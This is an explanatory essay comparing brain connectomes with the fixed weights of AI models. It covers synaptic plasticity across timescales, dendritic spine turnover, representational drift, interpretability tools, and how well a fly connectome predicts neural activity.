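# Changing Synapses and Fixed Weights: What a Snapshot Reveals About a Brain or an AI Model

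## What a snapshot must contain to explain a computation

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, which researchers make from preserved tissue. Its nearest counterpart in artificial intelligence is a file of weights, the numbers set by training that determine how an artificial neural network (such as the language model behind a chatbot) turns inputs into outputs. Both are snapshots of a system's parts and their settings at one moment, and people study them to understand how the system works. Synapses keep changing throughout an animal's life, but a deployed language model usually runs on the same weights from one day to the next, so a snapshot of its weights stays accurate for longer. How much this helps researchers depends on what else changes while the model is in use.

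### Neurons, synapses and wiring diagrams

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through a nervous system. Chang (2024), in *Bridging complexity through integrative systems neuroscience*, recounts how Camillo Golgi thought nervous tissue was one continuous net, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal held that it consisted of individual cells. The electron microscope later confirmed Cajal's view by showing gaps between the cells. The junction across such a gap is a synapse. When the neuron on one side fires, it releases a chemical that makes the neuron on the other side more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). The strength of the synapse is the size of that effect.

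Chang gives figures of 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections for the roundworm *C. elegans*, some 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses for an adult fruit fly brain, and 86 billion neurons for a human brain. The worm's connectome was mapped first, nearly 40 years ago. Kyllmann and Keesey describe in *Connectomes* (2026) how researchers traced the worm's neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) later presented a map of the whole adult fly brain.

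Even a finished map of a brain's wiring leaves out a good deal. Kyllmann and Keesey call a connectome a static picture of one particular brain, and note that the number of synapses between two neurons does not translate directly into how strongly one drives the other. The wiring also doesn't show how excitable each cell is, or which neuromodulators (chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole circuits) were present at the time. *Disentangling how the brain is wired* (2024) adds electrical synapses and signalling by chemicals that spread through the tissue to these omissions, because electron microscopy detects neither. As a result, two brains with identical wiring diagrams may perform different computations. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that the same circuit can carry out different functions depending on the neuromodulators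 around it.

### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

Artificial neurons are much simpler than the cells they take their name from. Each one, as He and colleagues describe it, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the inputs, often the outputs of other units. The w's are the weights, and φ is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation, a value the network computes while it processes a particular input. Most networks also add a constant called a bias to the sum. The weights and biases together make up the model's parameters.

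Training sets these numbers by exposing the model to very large amounts of data. Inference is the use of the trained model on new data. Both definitions follow the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress. Schlag and colleagues (2021) note in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that in a standard network, the weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. A frozen model is one whose stored weights do not change while it is in use.

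*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) surveys many of the tools researchers use to work with these quantities. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from activations. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that steering can also show whether an internal feature causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one concept a person can recognise. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers have found to carry out a particular task. Any finding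 made with these tools is, strictly, about one set of weights.

### Settings and state

A photograph of a swinging pendulum shows where the weight is but not which way it is moving, so nobody can tell from it where the weight will be a moment later. The photograph captures only part of the pendulum's state. A system's state consists of the quantities that change as it runs and affect what it does next. Anyone who knows the whole state at one instant, and every input from then on, can work out what follows without knowing the past.

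For a neural network of either kind, two rules describe the whole process:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t); w(t))

w(t+1) = G(w(t), s(t), u(t))

Here t is the step number, u(t) is the input, s(t) is the network's activity, and w(t) is the list of its connection strengths, or settings. F produces the next activity from the current activity, input and settings. G is the learning rule, which produces the next settings. In a brain, G stands for synaptic plasticity (any change in the strength or existence of a synapse), and during the training of a model it stands for the training algorithm. In a frozen model, G leaves the settings unchanged, so w(t+1) = w(t) at every step and only the equation for s matters.

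In a language model, one step is one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The newest token is u(t), and s(t) is whatever the model carries forward from the earlier text. In practice, s(t) is mostly the key-value cache, a store of vectors computed from that text. Language models usually choose the next token partly at random, and u includes the random draws. A brain is harder to describe this way. He and colleagues point out that neurons can fire differently in two identical experiments, whereas engineers can choose how much randomness an artificial network has. For a brain, F may therefore give only the probabilities of what comes next.

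A single synapse is enough to show what G does. Suppose a unit fires whenever it receives a signal of at least 1. Its only incoming synapse has a strength of 0.8, and each use increases that strength by 0.4.

- An input of 1 arrives. The signal is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, the unit stays silent, and the connection grows to 1.2.
- The same input arrives again. The signal is now 1 × 1.2 = 1.2, and the unit fires.

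A unit with its connection frozen at 0.8 would never fire, however often the input came. Suppose an investigator measures the changing connection after the first input and before the second. The reading of 1.2 is accurate, but it leads to the wrong conclusion that the unit fired the first time. To recover the first response, the investigator also needs to know G and how many times the connection has been used. With both, the investigator can subtract 0.4 once to get 0.8. If the connection has a ceiling of 1.2, even this fails, because many different histories end at the same value.

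### Olah's comparison, and three benefits inside it

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the AI researcher Chris Olah lists reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains, though he acknowledges that his knowledge of neuroscience is limited. A researcher can record every unit's response to millions of images, without noise. If the recording turns out to lack something, the researcher can go back to the same neurons, "which haven't changed at all". The researcher also has both the wiring and the weights, whereas a neuroscientist with a complete connectome would still not know how strong each connection was, or whether it excited or inhibited.

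Researchers can also all study the same model. Olah's example is InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which unit 4c:447 detects cars. Anyone with a copy can check this finding and build on it. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron cannot share that neuron with a colleague, and soon loses access to it because electrodes have to come out, animals die, and neurons change.

One item on the list is slightly out of date, because researchers can now sometimes determine the sign of a connection, though its strength remains hard to measure. For example, Kyllmann and Keesey describe a type of fly neuron, LT52, that researchers concluded inhibits its targets, based on the connectome and the cell's chemical transmitter.

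Olah's remarks combine three benefits that can come apart: the record is complete, it stays valid, and the system can run again from it.

A record is complete if it contains every quantity that enters the computation. The weights of a frozen network, together with the code that uses them, are a complete record of its settings, but having that record is far from understanding it. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah said the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Methods have since improved, and Huang and colleagues report sparse autoencoders trained on models as large as GPT-4, but a dictionary of concepts is still far from an account of every weight. Access to the complete record also varies. USCC distinguishes open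 models, whose developers publish the weights, from closed ones, which outsiders can use only through the developer's interface, so nobody outside the company has the snapshot.

How long a snapshot stays accurate depends on G. A correct measurement of a weight stays correct for as long as G leaves that weight unchanged, even if the rest of the network has not been measured. Even a flawless scan of every synapse in a living brain would begin to go out of date as the animal learned.

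Rerunning means starting the system again from the record, with the same input or an altered one, and watching what happens. This is the most demanding use of a snapshot, because it requires the activity s, the settings w, and a way to put both back into a working copy. Nobody can return a living brain to an earlier state, however good the record, but restoring a model only requires loading files. If a developer changes a model's weights but keeps a checkpoint (a saved copy of the old ones), an investigator can still run the old version, even though findings about it may no longer hold for the version now in use.

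InceptionV1 is an easy case because it takes in one image, returns a label and carries nothing over to the next image. Its weights and the image together determine everything it computes. But when a language model is halfway through a long conversation, a copy of its weights without the conversation does not determine its next word.

### Why "brains change, models do not" is too crude

Synapses that change during a computation are part of the brain's state, along with the firing of its neurons. They therefore play a different part from a model's fixed weights, although the slogan compares the two directly. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) observe that working memory lasts from about a tenth of a second to minutes, which is too long for neural activity to sustain easily on its own and too short for the slower kinds of plasticity. They suggest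 that the brain holds such memories partly, or even mainly, in brief changes to its synapses.

They also built an artificial network that works this way. At each step, the temporary part of every connection shrinks to 95 percent of its value and gains half the product of the activities at its two ends. The network read strings of letters paired with digits, then one of the letters again, and had to supply the matching digit. With 20 recurrent units, it was wrong 1.8 percent of the time, while an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) of the same size was wrong 60.8 percent of the time. With 100 units, neither network made errors, so the temporary changes help by letting a small network hold more. The network held the digit in connections that had changed a few steps earlier, so a record of its trained weights would not contain it.

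Clark and Abbott (2023), in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics*, show by mathematics and simulation how badly a snapshot can mislead when it leaves out G. In their model each connection W between units i and j has a fixed random part J and a changing part A:

W_ij(t) = J_ij + A_ij(t)

The changing part, A, follows a Hebbian rule, growing when the two units are active together and decaying otherwise. When this plasticity is strong enough, the network's activity is chaotic for as long as A can change. If A is halted at any instant, the activity settles into a steady pattern close to the one it had at that moment, and the chaos returns once A can change again. An investigator who copied every connection strength exactly and simulated the network with those strengths fixed would therefore see the activity settle, even though it never does in the original network.

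The changes responsible are easy to overlook because they are small. As a network grows, the fixed part of each connection shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of units, while the changing part shrinks in proportion to the number itself. In a network of 10,000 units, the changing parts are therefore smaller by a factor of roughly a hundred. The theory covers randomly wired networks, and if plasticity is weak, the halted network stays chaotic. It is not known how closely any real brain resembles the case of strong plasticity.

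The other half of the slogan is also wrong, because a frozen model's state changes with every token. It can therefore behave differently late in a conversation than at the start, even though its weights are the same. The state begins from a known, empty starting point, so someone who has the weights, the full text and a record of the random draws can in principle recompute every activation. A brain has no such starting point, and there is no full record of its inputs.

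What matters, then, is which of the changing quantities a snapshot captures, and how fast the others change.

| Quantity | How fast it changes | What the usual snapshot holds |
|---|---|---|
| Firing of neurons | About 10 milliseconds | Nothing |
| Brief changes to synapses | A tenth of a second to minutes | Nothing direct |
| Lasting changes to synapses | Minutes to hours, or longer | Wiring at one moment, with strengths only hinted at |
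| A model's activations | Every token | Nothing, but weights and text allow recomputation |
| A model's context (the text before it) | Every token | Nothing, unless someone keeps the text |
| A frozen model's weights | Not at all during use | Everything |

Many products add to the lower half of this table. Software around a model may store notes that change from day to day. Developers may also keep training a model after its release, in which case the last row holds only until the next update.

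## How synapses change, from milliseconds to months

In a brain, the learning rule G is a set of processes that act over very different timescales. The effects of some fade within a second, while others change a synapse for weeks or remove it.

Most of the evidence comes from excitatory synapses in rats and mice. The sending neuron's signal travels along a fibre called the axon, whose endings hold transmitter in small packets called vesicles. Receptors on the receiving neuron's branches, or dendrites, detect the transmitter. According to the review *Spatiotemporal dynamics of dendritic spines in the living brain*, more than 90 percent of excitatory synapses in the mammalian brain sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions from a dendrite. Stronger synapses tend to have larger spines, so researchers often estimate strength from the size of the spine or of the protein scaffold inside it.

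### Changes that fade within seconds

The fastest changes happen in the axon's ending. Each spike (the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires) lets calcium into the ending, and the calcium makes some of the vesicles release their transmitter. If another spike arrives before the calcium has cleared, a larger share of the vesicles release theirs, an effect called short-term facilitation. But the ending needs time to replace the vesicles it has used, so fewer are available for the second spike. This is called short-term depression. Both effects usually wear off within seconds.

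Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram developed a model in the 1990s that covers both. Let x be the fraction of vesicles ready for release and u the share of those that a spike releases. Between spikes, x recovers towards 1 and u decays towards 0:

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_d

du/dt = −u/τ_f

When a spike arrives, u jumps, the synapse produces its response, and x falls by the amount released:

u → u + U(1 − u)

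response = A·u·x

x → x − u·x

A is the lasting strength of the synapse, and U is the share of vesicles that a spike releases after a long rest. The time constant τ_d sets how fast the vesicles recover, and τ_f sets how fast the facilitation fades.

Suppose three spikes arrive 50 milliseconds apart at a synapse with A = 1, U = 0.15, τ_f = 750 milliseconds and τ_d = 50 milliseconds. The first spike raises u from 0 to 0.15 while x is 1, so the response is 0.15 and x drops to 0.85. Over the next 50 milliseconds, u decays to 0.140 and x recovers to 0.945. The second spike raises u to 0.140 + 0.15 × 0.860 = 0.269, so the response is 0.269 × 0.945 = 0.254. The table also shows the third spike and a depressing synapse with U = 0.45, τ_f = 50 milliseconds and τ_d = 750 milliseconds.

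| Synapse and spike | u | x | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating, spike 1 | 0.150 | 1.000 | 0.150 |
| Facilitating, spike 2 | 0.269 | 0.945 | 0.254 |
| Facilitating, spike 3 | 0.364 | 0.886 | 0.323 |
| Depressing, spike 1 | 0.450 | 1.000 | 0.450 |
| Depressing, spike 2 | 0.541 | 0.579 | 0.313 |
| Depressing, spike 3 | 0.559 | 0.313 | 0.175 |

The depressing synapse starts three times as strong as the facilitating one, but a tenth of a second later it is only about half as strong. A and U have not changed in either synapse, so even a perfect record of the lasting settings would not show which synapse is stronger at a given moment. Working that out also requires the time constants and the spike times from the last few seconds. Earlier spikes have little effect on the current values of u and x.

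### Changes that outlast the activity behind them

Longer-lasting changes begin when a synapse is active while the receiving neuron is already strongly excited. NMDA receptors in the spine then open and let in calcium. A large, brief rise in calcium leads the cell to enlarge the spine and add AMPA receptors, which carry most of the synapse's current. This process is called long-term potentiation (LTP). A smaller, more prolonged rise leads the cell to remove receptors, a process called long-term depression (LTD). Both develop within minutes and can last for hours, days or longer.

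The parts of a synapse change at different rates. Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, note that after strong stimulation the spine swells first, and the scaffold inside it grows to match two to three hours later. In tissue preserved during that gap, spine size and scaffold size, the two usual indicators of a synapse's strength, would give different estimates.

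The order of spikes matters as well. Researchers who controlled the timing of individual spikes found that many synapses strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaken when it fires just after. If Δt is the time from the sender's spike to the receiver's, a common summary of this spike-timing rule is:

Δw = c₊·exp(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt is positive

Δw = −c₋·exp(Δt/τ₋) when Δt is negative

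Here c₊ and c₋ are the largest possible changes, and both time constants are often around 20 milliseconds. At that value, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61 percent of the largest change and a gap of 60 milliseconds only 5 percent. The details vary with the type of cell, the position of the synapse and the neuromodulators present.

A window of tens of milliseconds is too short to link events that are seconds apart, such as passing a landmark and then reaching food. Behavioural-timescale plasticity can bridge that gap. It occurs in CA1, part of the hippocampus, which animals need for remembering places and events. A plateau potential, a large electrical event in the dendrites that lasts a few hundred milliseconds, triggers the plasticity. It can strengthen inputs that were active several seconds before or after it, and a single plateau potential may be enough to make a cell fire at a particular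 location from then on. How long the changes last at individual synapses is less clear. Rais and Wiegert (2026), in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, point out that recent experiments triggered this kind of plasticity with light and measured the cells' inputs afterwards, but did not follow the same synapses over time.

Synapses on the same neuron can also follow different rules. In a *Science* study from April 2025, William Wright and colleagues at the University of California San Diego trained mice to work a lever for a reward and imaged individual synapses in the motor cortex as the animals learned. Popular Science's *Scientists watch how mice learn, one synapse at a time* reports their findings on pyramidal neurons, which have apical dendrites at the top of the cell and basal dendrites at its base. Apical synapses formed clusters related to the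 task, and basal synapses did so much less. Apical synapses tended to strengthen when they were active together with their neighbours on the dendrite, while basal synapses tended to strengthen when they were active as the whole cell fired. To run G forwards or backwards from a snapshot, an investigator would need to know which rule applies at each synapse.

### Change without learning

Synapses also change when no particular experience is causing the change. In *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity*, Minerbi, Kahana and colleagues (2009) grew neurons from the cortex of newborn rats on glass dishes fitted with 59 electrodes. They attached a fluorescent tag to a scaffold protein and photographed the same synapses every half hour for days. To measure remodelling, they ranked each neuron's synapses by size and tracked how far the ranks shifted,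 so growth or shrinkage common to all the synapses did not count.

They then added tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops neurons from firing. Across 505 synapses on four neurons, the ranks shifted about half as fast in the 30 hours after the poison as in the 30 hours before it. Measurement noise can't explain the remodelling that continued without firing, because chemically preserved cells under the same microscope showed practically no change.

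Activity also limited how much synapses varied in size. While the network was active, large synapses tended to shrink and small ones to grow. When firing stopped, this tendency disappeared and the sizes spread further apart.

Dvorkin and Ziv wanted to know how much of a synapse's change in size comes from its own history of activity. They used the fact that one axon often makes several synapses on the same dendrite. Those synapses receive the same spikes, so if activity determined their size, they should grow and shrink together. In cultured rat neurons, the size changes of such pairs had an average correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.06 for pairs fed by different axons. Measurement error meant that even perfectly matched synapses would have reached only 0.78. This leads to three shares:

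- The synapse's own activity history: (0.34 − 0.06)/0.78 ≈ 0.36
- Processes affecting the whole cell or dendrite: 0.06/0.78 ≈ 0.08
- Spontaneous change at the single synapse: (0.78 − 0.34)/0.78 ≈ 0.56

Dvorkin and Ziv round these to 40, 10 and 50 percent. The 40 percent is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, because they combined the highest correlation they found for matched pairs with the lowest for unmatched ones.

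Neurons in a dish lack the neuromodulators that may strengthen the effect of activity on synapses in a living brain. To address this, Dvorkin and Ziv used 124 matched pairs of synapses from an electron microscope reconstruction of mouse cortex. Sizes within the pairs correlated at 0.23, the same as in their cultures. If activity controlled synapse size more tightly in the living brain, the correlation should have been higher. This supports their estimate only indirectly, because it compares sizes at one moment rather than changes over time.

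Over two days, the size of a typical synapse in these cultures spontaneously varied over a range equal to 37 percent of its average, while standard methods of inducing LTP enlarge synapses by about 33 percent. An investigator who finds a large synapse in preserved tissue therefore can't tell from its size alone whether learning enlarged it.

Some fluctuations in spine size reverse quickly. For *Linking spontaneous and stimulated spine dynamics* (2023), Eggl, Chater and colleagues blocked firing in slices of hippocampus and measured the same spines repeatedly over 55 minutes. A spine that grew between two measurements tended to shrink by the next one, while the average size barely changed.

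For changes over hours and days, Statman, Kaufman and colleagues (2014), in *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process*, found that a simple random process reproduces much of what happens in culture:

x(t+1) = ε(t)·x(t) + η(t)

Here x is the size of a synapse, ε is a random factor that multiplies it and η is a random amount added to it, both drawn anew at each step. In 1,087 synapses followed for a day, ε averaged an estimated 0.9923 per half-hour step. For a synapse of average size, η offsets this shrinkage on average, so the expected gap between any synapse's size and the average is multiplied by 0.9923 at each step. After a day, 0.9923⁴⁸ ≈ 0.69 of the gap remains, so a synapse that starts at twice the average size should be at about 1.69 times the average. The gap halves about every 45 hours. If that continued for a week, only about 7 percent would be left, and the original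 measurement would be of very little use for estimating the synapse's current size.

That calculation treats all synapses as statistically alike, so it probably underestimates how long the measurement stays valid. The 2026 study *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* followed 871 spines in CA1 of living mice for 13 days, and their ranking by size stayed moderately consistent.

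### How fast spines come and go

Neurons in a dish also lose synapses far faster than neurons in an animal normally do. *The Stability of Glutamatergic Synapses Is Independent of Activity Level* (Quinn, Kolar and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 40 percent of the synapses present in cultures on one day were gone the next. Measuring the rate in a real brain requires imaging the same dendrites repeatedly in a living animal.

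The highest well-known figure for spine turnover comes from the hippocampus. Pfeiffer, Poll and colleagues (2018), in *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus*, removed some of the cortex above the hippocampus in mice, put a window in its place and imaged CA1 dendrites with a super-resolution microscope. Of the spines present on the first day, 78.1 percent were still there after two days and 60.8 percent after four. New spines appeared about as fast as old ones disappeared, so the density stayed close to 2.3 per micrometre.

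Losing 40 percent in four days sounds as though the whole population would soon be gone. If every spine had the same chance of disappearing each day, the half-life h would follow from the 60 percent that survive:

0.6 = 2^(−4/h), so h = 4 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.6) ≈ 5.4 days

But the result on day four would be the same if half the spines were permanent and the other half had a half-life of 1.7 days.

| Time since first image | Survivors if all spines are alike | Survivors if half are permanent |
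|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 77% | 72% |
| 4 days | 60% | 60% |
| 16 days | 13% | 50% |
| 30 days | 2% | 50% |

The two populations barely differ in the first four days, the only period Pfeiffer and colleagues observed. Their day-two figure is slightly closer to the column where all spines are alike, but 14 dendrites from three mice are too few to tell the two populations apart. The spines' shapes did suggest a mixture. About half of the spines present in all three sessions had the large-headed "mushroom" form, compared with 7 percent of those present in only one or two.

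A longer study supports the same conclusion. Rais and Wiegert followed 929 spines in CA1 for 16 days in awake mice, using a conventional two-photon microscope. Of all the spines they saw, 19.7 percent were present in every session, 17.8 percent were present at the start and later vanished, 16.9 percent appeared and stayed, and 45.6 percent were transient. These figures imply that up to half of the spines present on the first day lasted the full 16 days. Conventional microscopes miss many small, short-lived spines, so this result is best compared with the 74.9 percent four-day survival that Pfeiffer and colleagues measured with the same type of microscope. If all spines were equally likely to disappear, that rate of loss would leave 31 percent after 16 days.

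There are other reasons to be careful with the 40 percent figure. Pfeiffer and colleagues imaged anaesthetised mice, and Rais and Wiegert note that repeated anaesthesia affects how stable spines are. Losing a spine also doesn't always mean losing a synapse. *Correlation of two-photon in vivo imaging and FIB/SEM microscopy* describes spines in mouse cortex that researchers tracked for eight days and then examined with an electron microscope. The transient spines often had no synapse, but those that lasted eight days or more always had one.

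Turnover in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet in humans, is usually slower:

- In the somatosensory cortex of adult mice, fewer than 5 percent of spines appeared or vanished over a week and fewer than 10 percent over eight weeks, according to *Long-term changes of spine dynamics and microglia after transient peripheral immune response*.
- In adult visual cortex, *Lamina-specific AMPA receptor dynamics following visual deprivation in vivo* reports that 68 percent of spines lasted through ten days of imaging.
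- In juvenile mice, the review *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* gives losses of 13 to 20 percent over two weeks, with far fewer new spines forming.

The two adult results differ widely, probably in part because the studies used different methods. The somatosensory study looked through thinned skull to avoid disturbing the brain's support cells, and the two studies also imaged different kinds of dendrites. According to a Columbia University teaching slide, a 2002 experiment in adult cortex found that half the spines lasted at least a month and the rest lasted a day or less.

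### Different neurons for the same task

If the connections keep changing, the activity they carry may change too. In *The brain in motion*, Mau, Hasselmo and Cai (2020) review recordings in which the set of neurons active during a familiar task changes over days or weeks, although the animal behaves the same way. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In a study published in 2013, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues used calcium signals to follow thousands of cells in the hippocampus's CA1 region for weeks as mice repeatedly explored a familiar environment. A different subset of cells represented the environment each day, and any two days' subsets had only 15 to 25 percent of their cells in common. The shared cells kept firing at the same spots, which was enough to work out the mouse's position accurately.

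Rais and Wiegert found something similar at individual synapses. Every four days they used light to activate the same group of neurons on the opposite side of the brain, and recorded which CA1 spines responded. Of the 175 spines that ever responded, about 82 percent did so in only one of the five sessions. Yet the share of spines responding on each dendrite stayed steady. Some of the variation between sessions may come from weak synapses that failed to release transmitter or gave a signal too faint to detect, rather than from rewiring.

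Researchers don't yet know whether spine turnover causes drift. Mau and colleagues point out that direct evidence would require imaging spines and the activity of whole cells together over long periods, and that changes in each cell's excitability could also contribute. Whatever the cause, drift makes it harder to match a wiring diagram with earlier recordings. If researchers recorded place cells a month before they preserved the tissue, many of those cells might no longer have been taking part.

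### How memories outlast synapses

In *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*, Trettenbrein (2016) argues that synapses turn over too quickly to hold memories that last a lifetime. In one experiment that supports this view, researchers restored a long-term memory in cultured neurons of the sea slug *Aplysia* after eliminating the synapses that had grown during learning. Trettenbrein suggests that memories may be stored in molecules inside the cell, in which case a perfect map of every synapse would not include them.

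The turnover figures alone don't support so drastic a conclusion, because small synapses are the most likely to vanish. Quinn and colleagues found that they disappeared about four times as often as large ones. This is compatible with the tendency of large synapses to shrink, since a large synapse can shrink a good deal without disappearing. Quinn and colleagues also used a toxin to stop some neurons from releasing any transmitter, and the synapses those neurons made were lost no faster than others. Mau and colleagues cite an estimate that a significant share of spines last for an animal's whole life, and suggest that these form a backbone for long-term memory while the rest keep changing.

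Memories may also depend on so many synapses that random changes largely cancel out. Dvorkin and Ziv cite an estimate that learning one new movement involves about 410,000 synapses in a mouse's motor cortex. The overall distribution of synapse sizes is also stable. Statman and colleagues saw it hold steady for days in active cultures while individual synapses grew and shrank. Mongillo, Rumpel and Loewenstein conclude in a theoretical study, *Inhibitory connectivity defines the realm of excitatory plasticity*, that inhibitory connections largely determine the cortex's patterns of activity. Those patterns could then persist even if the excitatory synapses that most imaging studies follow changed a great deal.

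More dendritic spines persist in the neocortex than in the hippocampus, which matches how long each region is thought to hold memories. Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015), in *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, note that the hippocampus of an adult mouse retains information for only about three to four weeks. Many neuroscientists think that longer-lasting memories come to depend on the neocortex.

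## What can be predicted from a single connectome

Researchers map a brain's wiring by chemically preserving the tissue, cutting it into very thin slices and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so the map shows the synapses as they were when the animal died. The map's usefulness depends on how much of the animal's activity and memory researchers can predict from features visible in the images.

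### What the images contain

The images show which neurons form synapses with each other, how many synapses join each pair, and how large each synapse is. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that connections in the adult fly brain typically have fewer than ten synapses, but 27 have more than a thousand. People who build models from these maps usually treat the number of synapses as a measure of a connection's strength.

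There is good evidence that the number of synapses in a connection predicts their total area. Barnes, Bonnéry and Cardona (2022), in *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila*, measured 540 synapses from 80 connections in the nervous system of fly larvae. The areas of single synapses varied about tenfold, but the number of synapses in a connection explained about 90 percent of the variation in their combined area. Area is in turn related to strength. Barnes and colleagues cite work in mouse cortex showing that synapse strength rose linearly with area. In rat cortex, *Layer-specific distribution and expression pattern of AMPA- and NMDA-type glutamate receptors* reports that area explained 73 to 86 percent of the variation in receptor numbers, depending on the receptor and the kind of synapse.

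But a synapse's strength also depends on how readily it releases transmitter. The average response to one spike is roughly:

response = N·p·q

N is the number of sites that can release a vesicle, p is the probability that a site does so, and q is the response to one vesicle. The probability p plays the same role as U in the model of short-term plasticity. We can roughly estimate N from the vesicles that electron microscope images can show at the membrane, and q from the area of the synapse, but the images don't show p directly.

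Suppose two synapses look identical, with N = 4 and q = 1. If p is 0.05 at one of them, its average response is 0.2, and it releases nothing on 0.95⁴ ≈ 81 percent of spikes. If p is 0.5 at the other, its average response is 2, ten times as strong, and it releases nothing on only 0.5⁴ ≈ 6 percent of spikes.

Real synapses differ about as much. *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses* (Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues, 2022) used a fluorescent sensor to detect transmitter at single synapses in slices of rat hippocampus. The chance that a spike released any transmitter ranged from 0.17 to 0.99, although all the synapses were of the same type. Raising the calcium in the surrounding fluid from 1 to 4 millimolar increased the average chance at the synapses tested from 0.26 to 0.87. In pairs of connected neurons, the same change made the receiving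 cell's response about six times as large. Calcium would not change this much in a healthy brain, but the result shows how far strength can shift while the wiring stays the same.

Calibration can recover some of the missing information, but it would have to be done separately for each type of neuron. *Correlative Live-Cell and Super-Resolution Imaging to Link Presynaptic Molecular Organisation With Function* explains that the number of waiting vesicles tracks release probability among synapses from one type of neuron, but that synapses from different types can look similar and still have different release probabilities. Even within a type, the number of synapses can be a poor guide to the strength of a connection. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* reports that, in recordings from pairs of neurons in rat cortex, the response varied 20-fold and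 was only weakly related to how many synapses joined the pair. The paper attributes most of the variation to release probability, while other researchers have attributed it to the number of release sites.

A connectome also lacks the short-term quantities u and x, which change within seconds, and the rule for how each synapse will change next. Researchers have to work out that rule from living tissue. Electrical synapses and neuromodulators are missing too.

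### Predicting activity in the fly's visual system

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) tested how much a map can predict despite these gaps. It modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The map supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each. Data on the cells' transmitters and receptors supplied each connection's sign (whether it excites or inhibits).

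The properties of the cells and synapses were still unknown. The researchers assumed that all neurons of one type share the same resting voltage and speed of response, and that individual synapses between the same two types are equally strong. These assumptions reduced the number of unknowns from more than a million to 734.

They assumed that the circuit's job is to detect motion, so they set those 734 numbers by training the model to estimate motion in film clips, with its wiring fixed, rather than by measuring them. They repeated the training 50 times, getting a different set of values each time, and compared the models with recordings from 26 earlier studies. They had not used any recordings of neural activity to build the models.

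Some visual neurons respond more to brightening and others to dimming. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons are the circuit's motion detectors and that the neurons feeding them do not prefer any direction.

Lappalainen and colleagues then withheld some of the information to find out which parts mattered.

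| What the researchers gave the model | Prediction of brightening or dimming preference | Prediction of motion responses |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training on motion | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, with random cell and synapse properties | Good | Poor |
| Connections between individual cells and their signs, without synapse counts, plus training | Good | Right about which cells prefer a direction, wrong about the direction |
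| Connections between cell types only, plus training | Poor | Poor |

Whether a cell responds to brightening or dimming follows almost directly from the wiring and from which connections are excitatory or inhibitory. Detecting motion requires comparing current light with light from a moment earlier, so it also depends on how fast each cell responds. The connectome doesn't include these response speeds, so the model had to learn them in training.

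Even the fully informed models sometimes disagreed. In real flies, the T4 subtype T4c responds to upward motion. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, downward motion or neither, with average errors on the film clips of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The upward group, which matches real flies, had the lowest error, but it was less than half a percent below that of the downward group. In the downward group, two types of neuron that feed T4c had also swapped their preferences for brightening and dimming. A recording from T4c would therefore rule out the wrong models and correct the predictions for its two inputs.

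This circuit is an unusually favourable case because biologists already knew what it computes and because it consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns. The researchers could therefore assemble the columns' wiring from partial maps of different tissue samples and repeat it across the eye, which produced a template for flies in general.

Its connections are also sparse, and Lappalainen and colleagues tested whether sparseness makes activity easier to predict from wiring, using artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They gave a second network the wiring of the first, trained it on the same task and compared the activity of matching units. The median correlation was 0.85 when only 10 percent of possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80 percent did. When they also gave the second network rough estimates of the first's connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at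 every density, so knowing the strengths matters most in densely connected circuits.

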